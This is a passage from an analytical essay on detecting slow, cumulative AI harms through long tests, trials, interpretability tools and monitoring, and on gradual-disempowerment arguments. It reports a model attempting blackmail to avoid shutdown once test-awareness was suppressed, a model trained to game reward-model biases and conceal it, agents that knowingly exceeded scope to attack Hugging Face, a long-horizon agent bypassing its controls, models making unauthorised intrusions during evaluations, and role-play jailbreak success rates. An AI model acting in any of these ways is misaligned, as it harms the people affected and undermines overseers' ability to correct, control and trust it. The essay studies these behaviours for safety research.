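Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which users asked fifty or a hundred times for the next text message to send a girlfriend, and received exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. A grader who saw just one of those exchanges in a release test would reasonably judge it harmless.

Longer tests help, but they need a source for the user's side of the conversation. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model rewrite the last answer. This is more realistic than inventing a user. However, the user was responding to the old model, so the test can't show how the conversation would have differed by the twentieth exchange with the new one. Anthropic tests whether Claude can correct course in real conversations that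 have already drifted somewhere concerning. This measures Claude's ability to recover from drift more directly than its tendency to cause it.

Warning signs can also be spread across conversations that each seem harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, kept for a limited time, that carry safety-relevant facts from earlier conversations into later ones. In tests where the danger emerged across conversations, the rate of safe responses from ChatGPT's default model improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates.

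These notes work because there is an act to prevent. Read together, the conversations suggest that somebody may be about to hurt themselves or another person, and OpenAI has so far limited the method to those dangers. A person who slowly stops making their own decisions is not planning any such act. Even a tester who read all of that person's conversations might see only someone who uses a chatbot a lot.

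### Effects that take weeks

Some effects develop only as people and a system adapt to each other. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that users change their behaviour in response to a system and find unintended uses for it. Test prompts cannot reproduce that process, so researchers have to follow people over time.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which Sharma and colleagues cite, reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more emotionally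 and have less contact with other people.

But the trial did not assign the amount of use, so it can't establish whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used ChatGPT more. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial also couldn't compare users with non-users. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being.

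Rarity is a much bigger problem in a trial than in a simulation, because recruiting people is harder than generating test conversations. If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, a random group of 981 would include one or two of them on average, with a 23% chance of including none. A trial of this size can detect a small shift in the average user but would provide little evidence about a severe effect on a few.

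Developers also have little time to test between updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Recruiting people, running a four-week trial and analysing the results would take up most of that interval, and the trial would still miss any harm that takes a year to develop.

### What developers report

Developers publish little even about the social effects that they could assess before release. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outside evaluators. They looked for seven subjects:

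- bias and stereotypes;
- sensitive content;
- unequal performance across groups;
- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content.

The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But they can't report authoritatively on things only the developer knows, such as the source of the training data. In interviews, developers indicated that they give such disclosures low priority unless they help a product's adoption or a rule requires them.

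Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model. Their survey therefore does not show how often anyone evaluates these effects, which are among those that matter most for cumulative failures. It also counts what developers publish, and some may test more than they report.

### Evaluation that continues after release

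If some harms take months to appear, evaluation has to continue after release. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose that bodies independent of the developer carry it out. They call their approach "lifespan-calibrated" because it takes account of the user's stage of life. They argue that developers test for a typical adult although many users are children, adolescents or old people. For each of six stages of life, they consider how well people understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, and whether they are still learning the skills they hand over to it.

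Simulated users with different vulnerabilities would test a system continuously, and specialists such as child psychologists and experts on ageing would investigate the findings. Monitors would also compare real use with a separate baseline for each age group, because longer sessions might be healthy in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents, and an average over all users would hide the difference.

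Williams and Scurrell accept that monitors would struggle to separate the effects of AI from those of school, family or money. Differences between age groups may also reflect the technology each generation grew up with. Their categories are still hypotheses, and they report no trial of the whole scheme. They suspect that people who hand over a skill while still learning it may never properly acquire it, but concede that the research behind this idea concerns adults and has not been extended to people still learning.

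Monitors also need to know what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to check statistically, throughout a system's use, whether it stays within stated limits. Their example of the difficulty is COMPAS, which American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same for each group. More data would not have settled which standard to apply. Auditors lack even this choice of established standards when they check for emotional reliance or fading judgement.

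The monitors in Williams and Scurrell's scheme would escalate incidents based on severity, adjusted for the user's vulnerability, rather than number, so one grave incident could trigger action where many minor ones would not. This approach suits sudden harm better than cumulative harm. Williams and Scurrell also recommend that regulators add up low-severity signals, as epidemiologists do, but they don't specify how many should prompt a response.

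## Can looking inside a model reveal slow harms?

Release tests judge a model by what it writes, while interpretability researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes in producing each word. To guard against a decisive failure, they look for a hidden aim before the model acts on it. Slow harms often involve no such aim. Interpretability can reveal them only if the model's activations are different when it contributes to the harm than when it doesn't. Kasirzadeh argues that work on social risks and work on existential risks can share such methods, and how far this is true depends on whether activations differ in this way.

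### Finding a hidden aim

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, now or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. The lens uses these averages to turn new activations into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, including words it never writes.

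The researchers used the lens on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to company emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the activations linked to "fake", "simulation" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on signs that the scenario was a test.

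The researchers also examined a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's lists even on neutral questions, but never for a comparison model. This was easier than a real audit because the researchers already knew which aim to look for. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which checks the tool but not the audits.

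### Turning a trait into a number

A trait such as sycophancy can leave a trace without any hidden aim. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits of character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a persona vector as a difference between two averages. For sycophancy, the method works as follows:

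1. Starting from a description of the trait in ordinary language, researchers have the model produce some answers that show it and some that don't.
2. They average the activations within each group.
3. They subtract the second average from the first, which gives the persona vector.
4. They measure how far the activations behind a new answer lie along that vector, which gives a score.

Suppose flattering answers score 8 on average and frank ones score 2. A rise from 2 to 7 over a conversation would then be a sign of growing flattery. To correct it, an engineer can subtract a multiple of the vector from the activations while the model writes.

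Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report in *The Assistant Axis* that persona vectors can also detect changes in character caused by further training. OpenAI's GPT-4o update introduced a change of this kind. Lu and colleagues looked for a broader direction that measures how close a model is to the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. For each model, they then subtracted the average activations across the characters from the average activations when the model answered as its usual self. They call the result the Assistant Axis.

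### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues tracked how three models moved along this axis during conversations in which more advanced models played the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 exchanges on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

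The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the position of the previous answer. Most of the build-up therefore seems to come from the user's messages becoming more personal or insistent, not from a hidden state that the model carries from one answer to the next. That makes monitoring easier, because a developer can score the current answer without adding up the small changes that led to it.

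A low score is a rough warning of harm. Lu and colleagues had Qwen and the other models play a character, then asked them harmful questions. Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39–0.52), accounting for about 15–27% of the variation. For example, an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Answers at the assistant end were very rarely harmful.

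The finding that coding keeps models stable may hold only for short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. It assessed only the models' behaviour, not their internals. A one-off intervention, which it calls an anchor, largely restored the intended tone, so developers may be able to correct some drift without changing the activations directly.

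### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues also tested a correction they call activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis, τ, and at selected layers changes the activations h according to

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis and h·v is the current position along it. If v has length one, τ is 5 and the current position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position back to 5. At a position of 7 the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. An ordinary answer is therefore mostly left alone.

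In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Overall performance did not fall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so at least a quarter would still succeed with it. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings, so capping may work somewhat less well on new tests. None of the four performance tests covered creative writing or role-play, where people may want the model to leave its usual character.

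The evidence on slow drift is much thinner. In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama encouraged a user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed such conversations with capping, the models expressed more doubt or suggested contact with other people. But these are only a handful of cases, and the user's messages stayed the same in each replay, so the replays don't show whether a real person would have listened to the steadier model or argued with it. The three models tested were also smaller than the leading ones, and none used extended reasoning.

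### Flattery over a long conversation

*FIGS* (2026) evaluates sycophancy over five exchanges. Of the failures its judge cited, only 6% were in the first reply and 57–63% were in the last two, compared with 20% and 40% if they had been spread evenly. The method may explain part of the difference, because the judge quotes the sentence that shows the failure most clearly, so an earlier, milder failure could go uncounted. Still, the first reply contained 1% of the most severe failures, so a test limited to one reply would miss nearly all of them.

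Activations can show how strongly a model leans towards a user's view. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) gave reasoning models prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. It then used the activations after each sentence to predict how much more probable the correct answer was than the suggested one. The best predictors explained 48–74% of the variation. They did 1.7 to 4.1 times better than predictors that assume a straight-line relationship. This is a problem for persona vectors, which rely on the same assumption because each is a single direction.

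Looking inside a model is sometimes less effective than reading its text. Activations detected sycophancy better than text by 15.2% in a model based on Llama, but text did better by 8.7% in a Falcon model. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that examples of sycophancy in two small Llama models fell into two distinct clusters, and that a detector trained on one worked poorly on the other. A detector built from cases of agreement on factual questions may therefore miss a model encouraging a lonely user's delusions, if the two kinds of sycophancy belong to different clusters.

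Correction looks more promising. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen by moving their activations towards roles such as a sceptic or a judge. Compared with a vector made specifically to target sycophancy, the best roles were 68% as effective in Gemma and 98% as effective in Qwen. The sceptic and judge vectors caused no errors on 16 factual questions, but the test was very small, and the effect on the models' general ability is unknown.

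So Kasirzadeh's claim largely holds for flattery. Capping activations along the same direction made models resist a single harmful prompt and kept them steadier in a conversation that gradually went wrong. The two dangers share a mechanism, in which the model moves away from its trained character.

### Habits and unspoken words

The Jacobian lens may be less useful against flattery than against blackmail. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the representations the lens picks out play no part in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems that required several unspoken reasoning steps fell to near zero.

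Blackmail takes several such steps, because the model has to connect the affair with the planned shutdown and work out what a threat would achieve. Agreeing with a user may take none if training has rewarded agreement often enough to make it automatic, and the lens would then list nothing unusual. The researchers warn that the lens might miss a well-practised misaligned behaviour in this way. A persona vector might still detect it, since the method only requires that the activations behind flattering answers differ from those behind frank ones, whether or not the model is disposed to put that difference into words.

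One of their experiments comes close to testing slow drift. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 twelve long conversations in which the assistant gradually departs from Claude's usual character. At the start of the assistant's turns, the lens often ranked "disclaimer" and "fictional" highly, which it did not do when Claude answered as itself. However, a different model wrote those conversations, so the result suggests only that Claude's activations register a departure from its usual character in text it is given. They might not do so when Claude's own answers drift.

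*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes a training method that could apply more directly to slow harms. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it to write a short reflection on the principles that applied. In later tests, which never asked for reflections, its score for dishonesty about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is the worst. Suppressing the activations linked to ethical words raised the score back to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked by changing what the model computes before it answers. A developer could try training a model in the same way to reflect on whether a user is becoming too dependent. However, these experiments concerned honesty and deception and did not measure what happens to people who use a model for months.

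### The same mistake in several models

Some slow harms depend on how many models make the same error. Suppose three banks each use a model that wrongly rejects 2% of good loan applicants. If the errors are independent, all three reject about 8 good applicants in a million. If the models make exactly the same errors, all three reject the same 20,000 in a million.

Inspecting one bank's model might show why it rejects a particular applicant, for instance because it gives too much weight to a postcode. But its activations would be the same whether or not the other two banks' models made the same mistake, so finding out whether all three reject the applicant requires comparing their decisions.

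Once someone has found a shared error, comparing the models' activations could help explain it. Models from different companies can be very similar inside. In all three of the models that Lu and colleagues compared, each made by a different company, the main direction along which the characters differed was very similar, with correlations above 0.92. So Kasirzadeh's claim holds in part here. Interpretability can help engineers repair the fault in each model, but it can't measure the harm that results when the models all make the same error.

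### Harm from correct work

In Kasirzadeh's imagined "perfect storm", automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Much of that could happen without any model making a mistake. For example, a model might prepare accounts correctly for two firms, one of which keeps its accountant to check the work while the other dismisses its accountant. If both firms send the same records and instructions, the model's activations are the same, so nobody could use interpretability methods to tell which firm's use of the model led to the dismissal.

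Sometimes a request does reveal its purpose, as when a manager asks for a plan to replace a whole department. The activations might then represent the coming job losses, and the lens might list "redundancy". But this would show only that the model represents a permitted request accurately. There would be no deception or drift to find, and a developer who blocked every such request would be making a decision about employment policy.

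The same applies when people lose influence to AI. If officials stop questioning an AI system's advice because it is usually good, their behavior has changed, but the system may compute exactly what it did when they checked every line. Kasirzadeh herself writes that researchers still have to identify what else they need before existing ethical frameworks can deal with catastrophic risks. To detect harm from systems that work correctly, researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as employment figures and records of how often people overrule its advice.

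## Would aligned AI systems still cause cumulative harm?

A model that does a firm's accounts correctly and puts an accountant out of work is aligned with the firm but arguably not with society. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes three meanings of "aligned" in AI research. A system may count as aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it, if it doesn't create or worsen undesirable social trends, or if it doesn't pursue aims that would lead it to take control from people.

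If "aligned" means that a system never worsens social trends, then aligned systems can hardly cause cumulative harm, by definition. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, also warns against inferring misalignment from harmful outcomes, because people could then explain every failure as misalignment and nobody could test the explanation. The question stays open if "aligned" means that a system does what its user or owner wants, honestly and with no hidden aim. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still gradually lose influence in a society full of such systems.

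### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues make their argument in six claims, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. Governments, markets and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep institutions that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions need their labour and thought.
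3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions influence one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If enough of them drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

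The argument depends most on the second claim. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need for people encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. They add that the need's importance is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can test the claim directly.

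The nearest comparison is with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI companies' profits replace taxes on people's work.

Suppose a government has a revenue of 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on citizens' work and spending. It could save 5 by closing universities, but a less skilled workforce would then pay 10% less tax. The government would lose 8 to save 5, so it keeps the universities open. Now suppose that AI companies pay 80 and citizens only 20. Closing the universities would still save 5 but cost only 2 in lost tax, so the government would gain 3. In this illustrative example, the government has a financial reason to close universities even if nobody in the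 finance ministry dislikes students and the AI system that does the calculation for the minister is accurate and obedient.

Elections might still stop the closures. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one, though it also still taxes its citizens heavily. But even the richest oil state depends on people to staff its police and army, and they can refuse orders. AI could remove that dependence too. Rentier states therefore make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how strong it would be in an established democracy. One reader commented that the essay by Kulveit and colleagues needed more concreteness, and gave rentier states as an example.

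### Why one institution might not rescue another

People normally expect institutions to keep each other in check. If automation impoverished workers, for example, the state could tax the companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

Influence between institutions can help or harm people. A state can regulate an industry, but the industry can also lobby the state and shape public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Many governments did eventually restrict tobacco advertising, and smoking fell. But the campaigners who pressed for those rules could vote and sue, and their governments still depended on people like them.

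State intervention can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people whose work nobody needs, they depend on it for income, while it no longer depends on their taxes. If the state protects people from manipulative AI-generated media, it gains power over what they read and hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would restore some of the balance, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to whatever is distorting public opinion.

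Finally, the same incentives act on all three institutions at once. Companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, states adopt it to keep up with other states, and individuals use it for practical help or companionship. An institution is best able to check another when it is not under the same pressure, as when a court rules against a company whose profits it has no stake in.

The checks might still work. A commenter on a follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, objects that people, though usually short-sighted, do sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives.

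### An earlier version, about misaligned systems

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an influential forum post, had already described a slow catastrophe in which society gets what it can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, because reports are easy to count. At first, the system lowers the count by preventing crime. As it improves, it finds ways to lower the count without preventing any crime, such as discouraging complaints or hiding police failures. Similarly, companies' profits and voters' satisfaction with new laws could rise without serving their original purposes.

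People would correct these problems for a while by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually this work would become too complex for them, and they would have to leave it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Christiano doubts there would be a single point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. The second part of the post describes a sudden ending, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating once society can no longer recover from their failure.

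Christiano presents both parts of his post as problems that arise if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. The post therefore doesn't show that aligned systems would cause cumulative harm, though people often cite it alongside *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the comments, Christiano writes that his median expectation is that people will solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

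Part of the mechanism would still operate in aligned systems, however, because owners often want the measurable thing itself. Jha and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see online. A system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its designers intended and still cause addiction or polarisation. Better intent alignment would make the system follow its designers' wishes more closely, but not those of its users.

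### When every adviser is right

Großmann argues more generally that obedient systems might not be enough because alignment "does not compose". Each system in a group can meet a standard that the group as a whole fails. If developers then align the group, the same problem returns when the group deals with other groups, institutions and changing incentives.

Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves 10 in wages, but those workers then buy less, which costs the ten firms 15 in total, or 1.5 each. An honest AI adviser loyal to its firm can therefore accurately say that replacing the staff would gain the firm 8.5, whatever the other firms do. If all ten take this advice, each saves 10 and loses 15, so every firm ends up 5 worse off, and the workers have lost their wages.

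This shows that aligning each system doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone, but not how often the result would be bad. The experiments Großmann cites are suggestive. In one, by Shen and colleagues, organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, even though the underlying models had been trained to follow the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. In another, by De Marzo and colleagues, agents' tendency to conform could drive a whole population towards the opposite of its members' default view. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's decision, even with identical models and prompts.

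These studies define alignment differently, and Großmann concedes that none of them shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing company Hugging Face doesn't show this either. According to the evaluation organisation METR, whose investigation Großmann quotes, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". The other agents' influence seems to have made matters worse, but an agent that knowingly exceeds its instructions is itself misaligned. Better alignment of each agent could have prevented that attack, but it would not have changed the advice to the ten firms.

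### Could aligned systems help people change course?

Carl Shulman gave the most direct defence of alignment as a remedy in the comments on Christiano's post. He considers a world of slow decline unstable. If people have fairly aligned AI, he expects them to use it immediately to make more aligned AI and, collectively, to reverse most of the damage, such as manipulation by platforms that maximise clicks. If they have already lost the power to reverse it, he expects them to lose nearly all control over the future. On this view, a long period in which AI is helpful but human influence fades is unlikely.

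Shulman's point supports a broader argument that good advice would prevent slow harm, although he made it six years before *Gradual Disempowerment* and about a story in which alignment had partly failed. People could ask an honest and competent AI system whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Christiano also suggests in the comments that intent alignment may let people build systems that help with risks other than alignment failures. An aligned system could warn people, speak for their interests, and help them reach agreements too complicated to negotiate alone.

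In the example of the ten firms, all three kinds of help would work. Each firm loses 5 if all of them replace their staff, so each has a reason to listen to a warning. The firms still control the decision, so they can also act on one. Their AI advisers could point out the trap, draft an agreement to keep the staff, and check that no firm breaks it.

Now suppose that the lost sales cost the ten firms only 8 in total for each firm that replaces its staff. If all ten do so, each saves 10 and loses 8, so every firm ends up 2 better off and only the workers lose. The firms could stop but have no motive to, so an adviser loyal to a firm has no reason to recommend it. The workers do want the firms to stop, and their own AI systems might explain the situation to them perfectly, but they can't threaten to strike if nobody needs their work. They would have to rely on votes, the law or their savings.

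Kulveit and colleagues' possible remedies include better forecasting, tools for collective bargaining, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with the competition that is pushing people out. A delegate can save a person time, identify a bad clause in a contract and find others with the same complaint, but it can't give the person something to bargain with. The other side may also have a better delegate, especially if it can pay for more computing power. Delegates would therefore help most while people still own property, hold jobs that matter and have governments that respond to them.

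Shulman's word "collectively" matters for the same reason. A company can have its AI systems make its next model more aligned with the company without consulting anyone else. But somebody would have to persuade or compel the companies that profit from click-maximising manipulation to reverse it. Some useful advice might also be unavailable, because a model trained to stay out of political conflict may say that the government needs radical reform but decline to explain how to force it through.

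People may also lose the motive to act. Großmann describes a "performative target shift", in which AI systems change the preferences and values by which people later judge them. For example, people who use AI systems every day may gradually come to accept them making more decisions. They might then hear an accurate warning and see nothing wrong with what it describes. Users' high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations on Claude.ai at least suggest that people don't always mind handing over their judgement. It would be hard to say whether people whose values had shifted in this way had changed their minds freely, and an aligned system that respected their wishes would have no clear reason to object.

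Good advice therefore helps most when the people who receive it would be harmed by the drift and still control its causes. It helps less when the people making the decision are the ones who benefit. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on their essay, also finds no good proposals and describes the problem as serious even if humanity survives the more sudden threats.

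### Does slow harm leave time to correct it?

Slow harm gives people more chances to notice a mistake and undo it, but they need to act while they still can. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a society that has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said people would eventually be unable to reverse this, both because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

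Alignment would help with one of these obstacles. Systems that do what their owners want will let the owners switch them off. This safeguard against sudden takeover would also protect against slow harm by helping to keep the change reversible. But if a country had stopped training engineers, doctors and officials years earlier, it might have nobody who could run its hospitals or power grid without AI. The owners might also not want to switch the systems off.

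The time available may also be short. In the comments on his post, Christiano suggests that an outright AI takeover might come on the order of a year after people lose their ability to steer society. The estimate assumes that alignment fails and technology advances extremely quickly, so it doesn't apply directly to aligned systems. But it does show that a process can be gradual in its mechanism and still move too fast for a legislature to respond.

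Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before AI can do every task. People have the most influence while wages are rising, because firms still need them and governments still tax them, but they have little reason to complain until wages collapse, when they have much less influence. If the future even roughly resembles this model, a warning would have to persuade people to give something up while they were getting richer.

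Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could work early, including legal requirements for human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to support human work. They also propose measuring human influence directly, so that people could notice a decline before wages fall. But they expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more wealth a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that keeps such limits may fall behind countries that don't.

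### Conflict and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts such as Kasirzadeh's scenario and the argument by Kulveit and colleagues treat society as too passive. He finds that both include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so any disturbance grows. Real societies also have feedback that slows change, because people who lose from a change organise against it.

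Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of 1830–34, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt the data that companies use for training. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He can imagine politics dividing between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

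He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's protections for workers might absorb some of the shock, for example, and the Chinese state has tighter control over how companies use AI. People in some places might therefore keep their influence after others had lost it. Shulman likewise imagines some states run by AI and others still under human control. Kulveit and colleagues, and Christiano before them, doubt that a more cautious state could keep up economically or militarily. This disagreement is unresolved, and it matters because a single prosperous country that kept its people in charge would give others an example to copy.

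The criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would resist and how. But they do address resistance, arguing that competitors would displace those who hold back and that a state with AI surveillance and automated forces could suppress a revolt before it became a threat. Christiano expected populist campaigns for reform but thought they would be badly directed. So the dispute is mainly about whether resistance would work.

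Jedlička's examples show that people readily find a motive to resist, but they give less reason to think people will have the means. He concedes that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing revolts were often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. The writers could put pressure on the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike works by withholding labour that somebody needs, so the automation that strikers oppose also weakens their strike. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd likewise lose their influence if machines can replace them.

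Jedlička's strongest point concerns timing. He uses the term "social singularity" for the moment when people's reactions to an expected technology become powerful enough to redirect it, possibly before it arrives. If people act on what they expect, they can resist before their wages collapse, while employers and governments still need them. The writers, for example, went on strike over AI while the studios still depended on their work. This weakens the claim that people would have a reason to resist only after losing the power to do so. But Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. He describes the outcomes as indeterminate, and his paper doesn't specify under what conditions resistance would change the course of events.

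### One design choice, several aims

Even a developer determined to prevent gradual disempowerment would have to choose between aims. Jha and colleagues use sycophancy as an example. Reducing it might make gradual disempowerment less likely, because a less sycophantic model is less likely to trap people in their own mistaken beliefs. To contradict users reliably, the model may need better access to established facts, or training to decline requests for help with pseudoscientific theories.

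Better access to facts could also increase the model's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. A model with a hidden aim could use that knowledge to recognise tests and behave well only while watched. Giving the model better access to facts would then help against a slow harm but weaken a defence against a sudden one.

Having a model override users' convictions could also conflict with the aim of preserving people's influence, because the company that decides when the model does this gains some power over what its users believe. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, that might itself concentrate power. A company could avoid this by making the model non-judgemental, but then the model would not correct people's mistakes.

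Jha and colleagues offer these as conceptual possibilities. One open question they list is how often reducing a model's factual errors measurably improves the abilities it would need to deceive its developers. They also accept that some measures, such as removing dangerous material from training data, serve several aims at once. The size of any conflict probably depends on the method. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used to keep models close to their trained character, adds no new facts about the world, so it may do little to increase situational awareness. But the developer would still decide which of a user's beliefs the model should resist.

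## Can watching trends give warning of a sudden failure?

People who act on a danger before it arrives, as the striking writers did, need some warning of it. A warning helps against a sudden failure only if the failure has precursors, meaning smaller events or measurable changes that come before it. Somebody must also measure those precursors and recognise what they mean while there is still enough time to respond.

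Curl's maintainers roughly met these conditions, because reports increased over months and they could change the project's rules in time. PocketOS did not meet them, because the weakness in its access token was not growing and the deletion was too quick to interrupt. Somebody could have found the weakness, but no trend would have drawn attention to it.

### Reviewing a sample afterwards

A company that can't check everything its AI system does can review a random sample of its acts afterwards. If it reviews 1% of them, it has a 1% chance of finding a single harmful act, but a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of finding at least one of 500. Reviewers who find one of 500 small harms can then look for the rest and prevent the next 500. If a single act caused a catastrophe, finding it in the sample comes too late to prevent the harm, and reviewers only learn how it happened.

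Sampling can still help against a sudden failure if the system tries and fails first. If it fails 20 times before it succeeds, a 1% sample has an 18% chance of including at least one failed attempt, and a 10% sample has an 88% chance.

Real precursors can be much rarer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. A 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review 39% of the runs. It reviewed every run, but only in late July, when the earliest breach was at least twelve weeks old.

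Checking every action as it happens can prevent harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole session and can pause it. OpenAI built the monitor after a model designed to work alone for long periods bypassed its controls, sometimes through steps that each looked acceptable. In replays of a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Such a monitor helps only if it is switched on and works faster than the agent.

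### When later correction is enough

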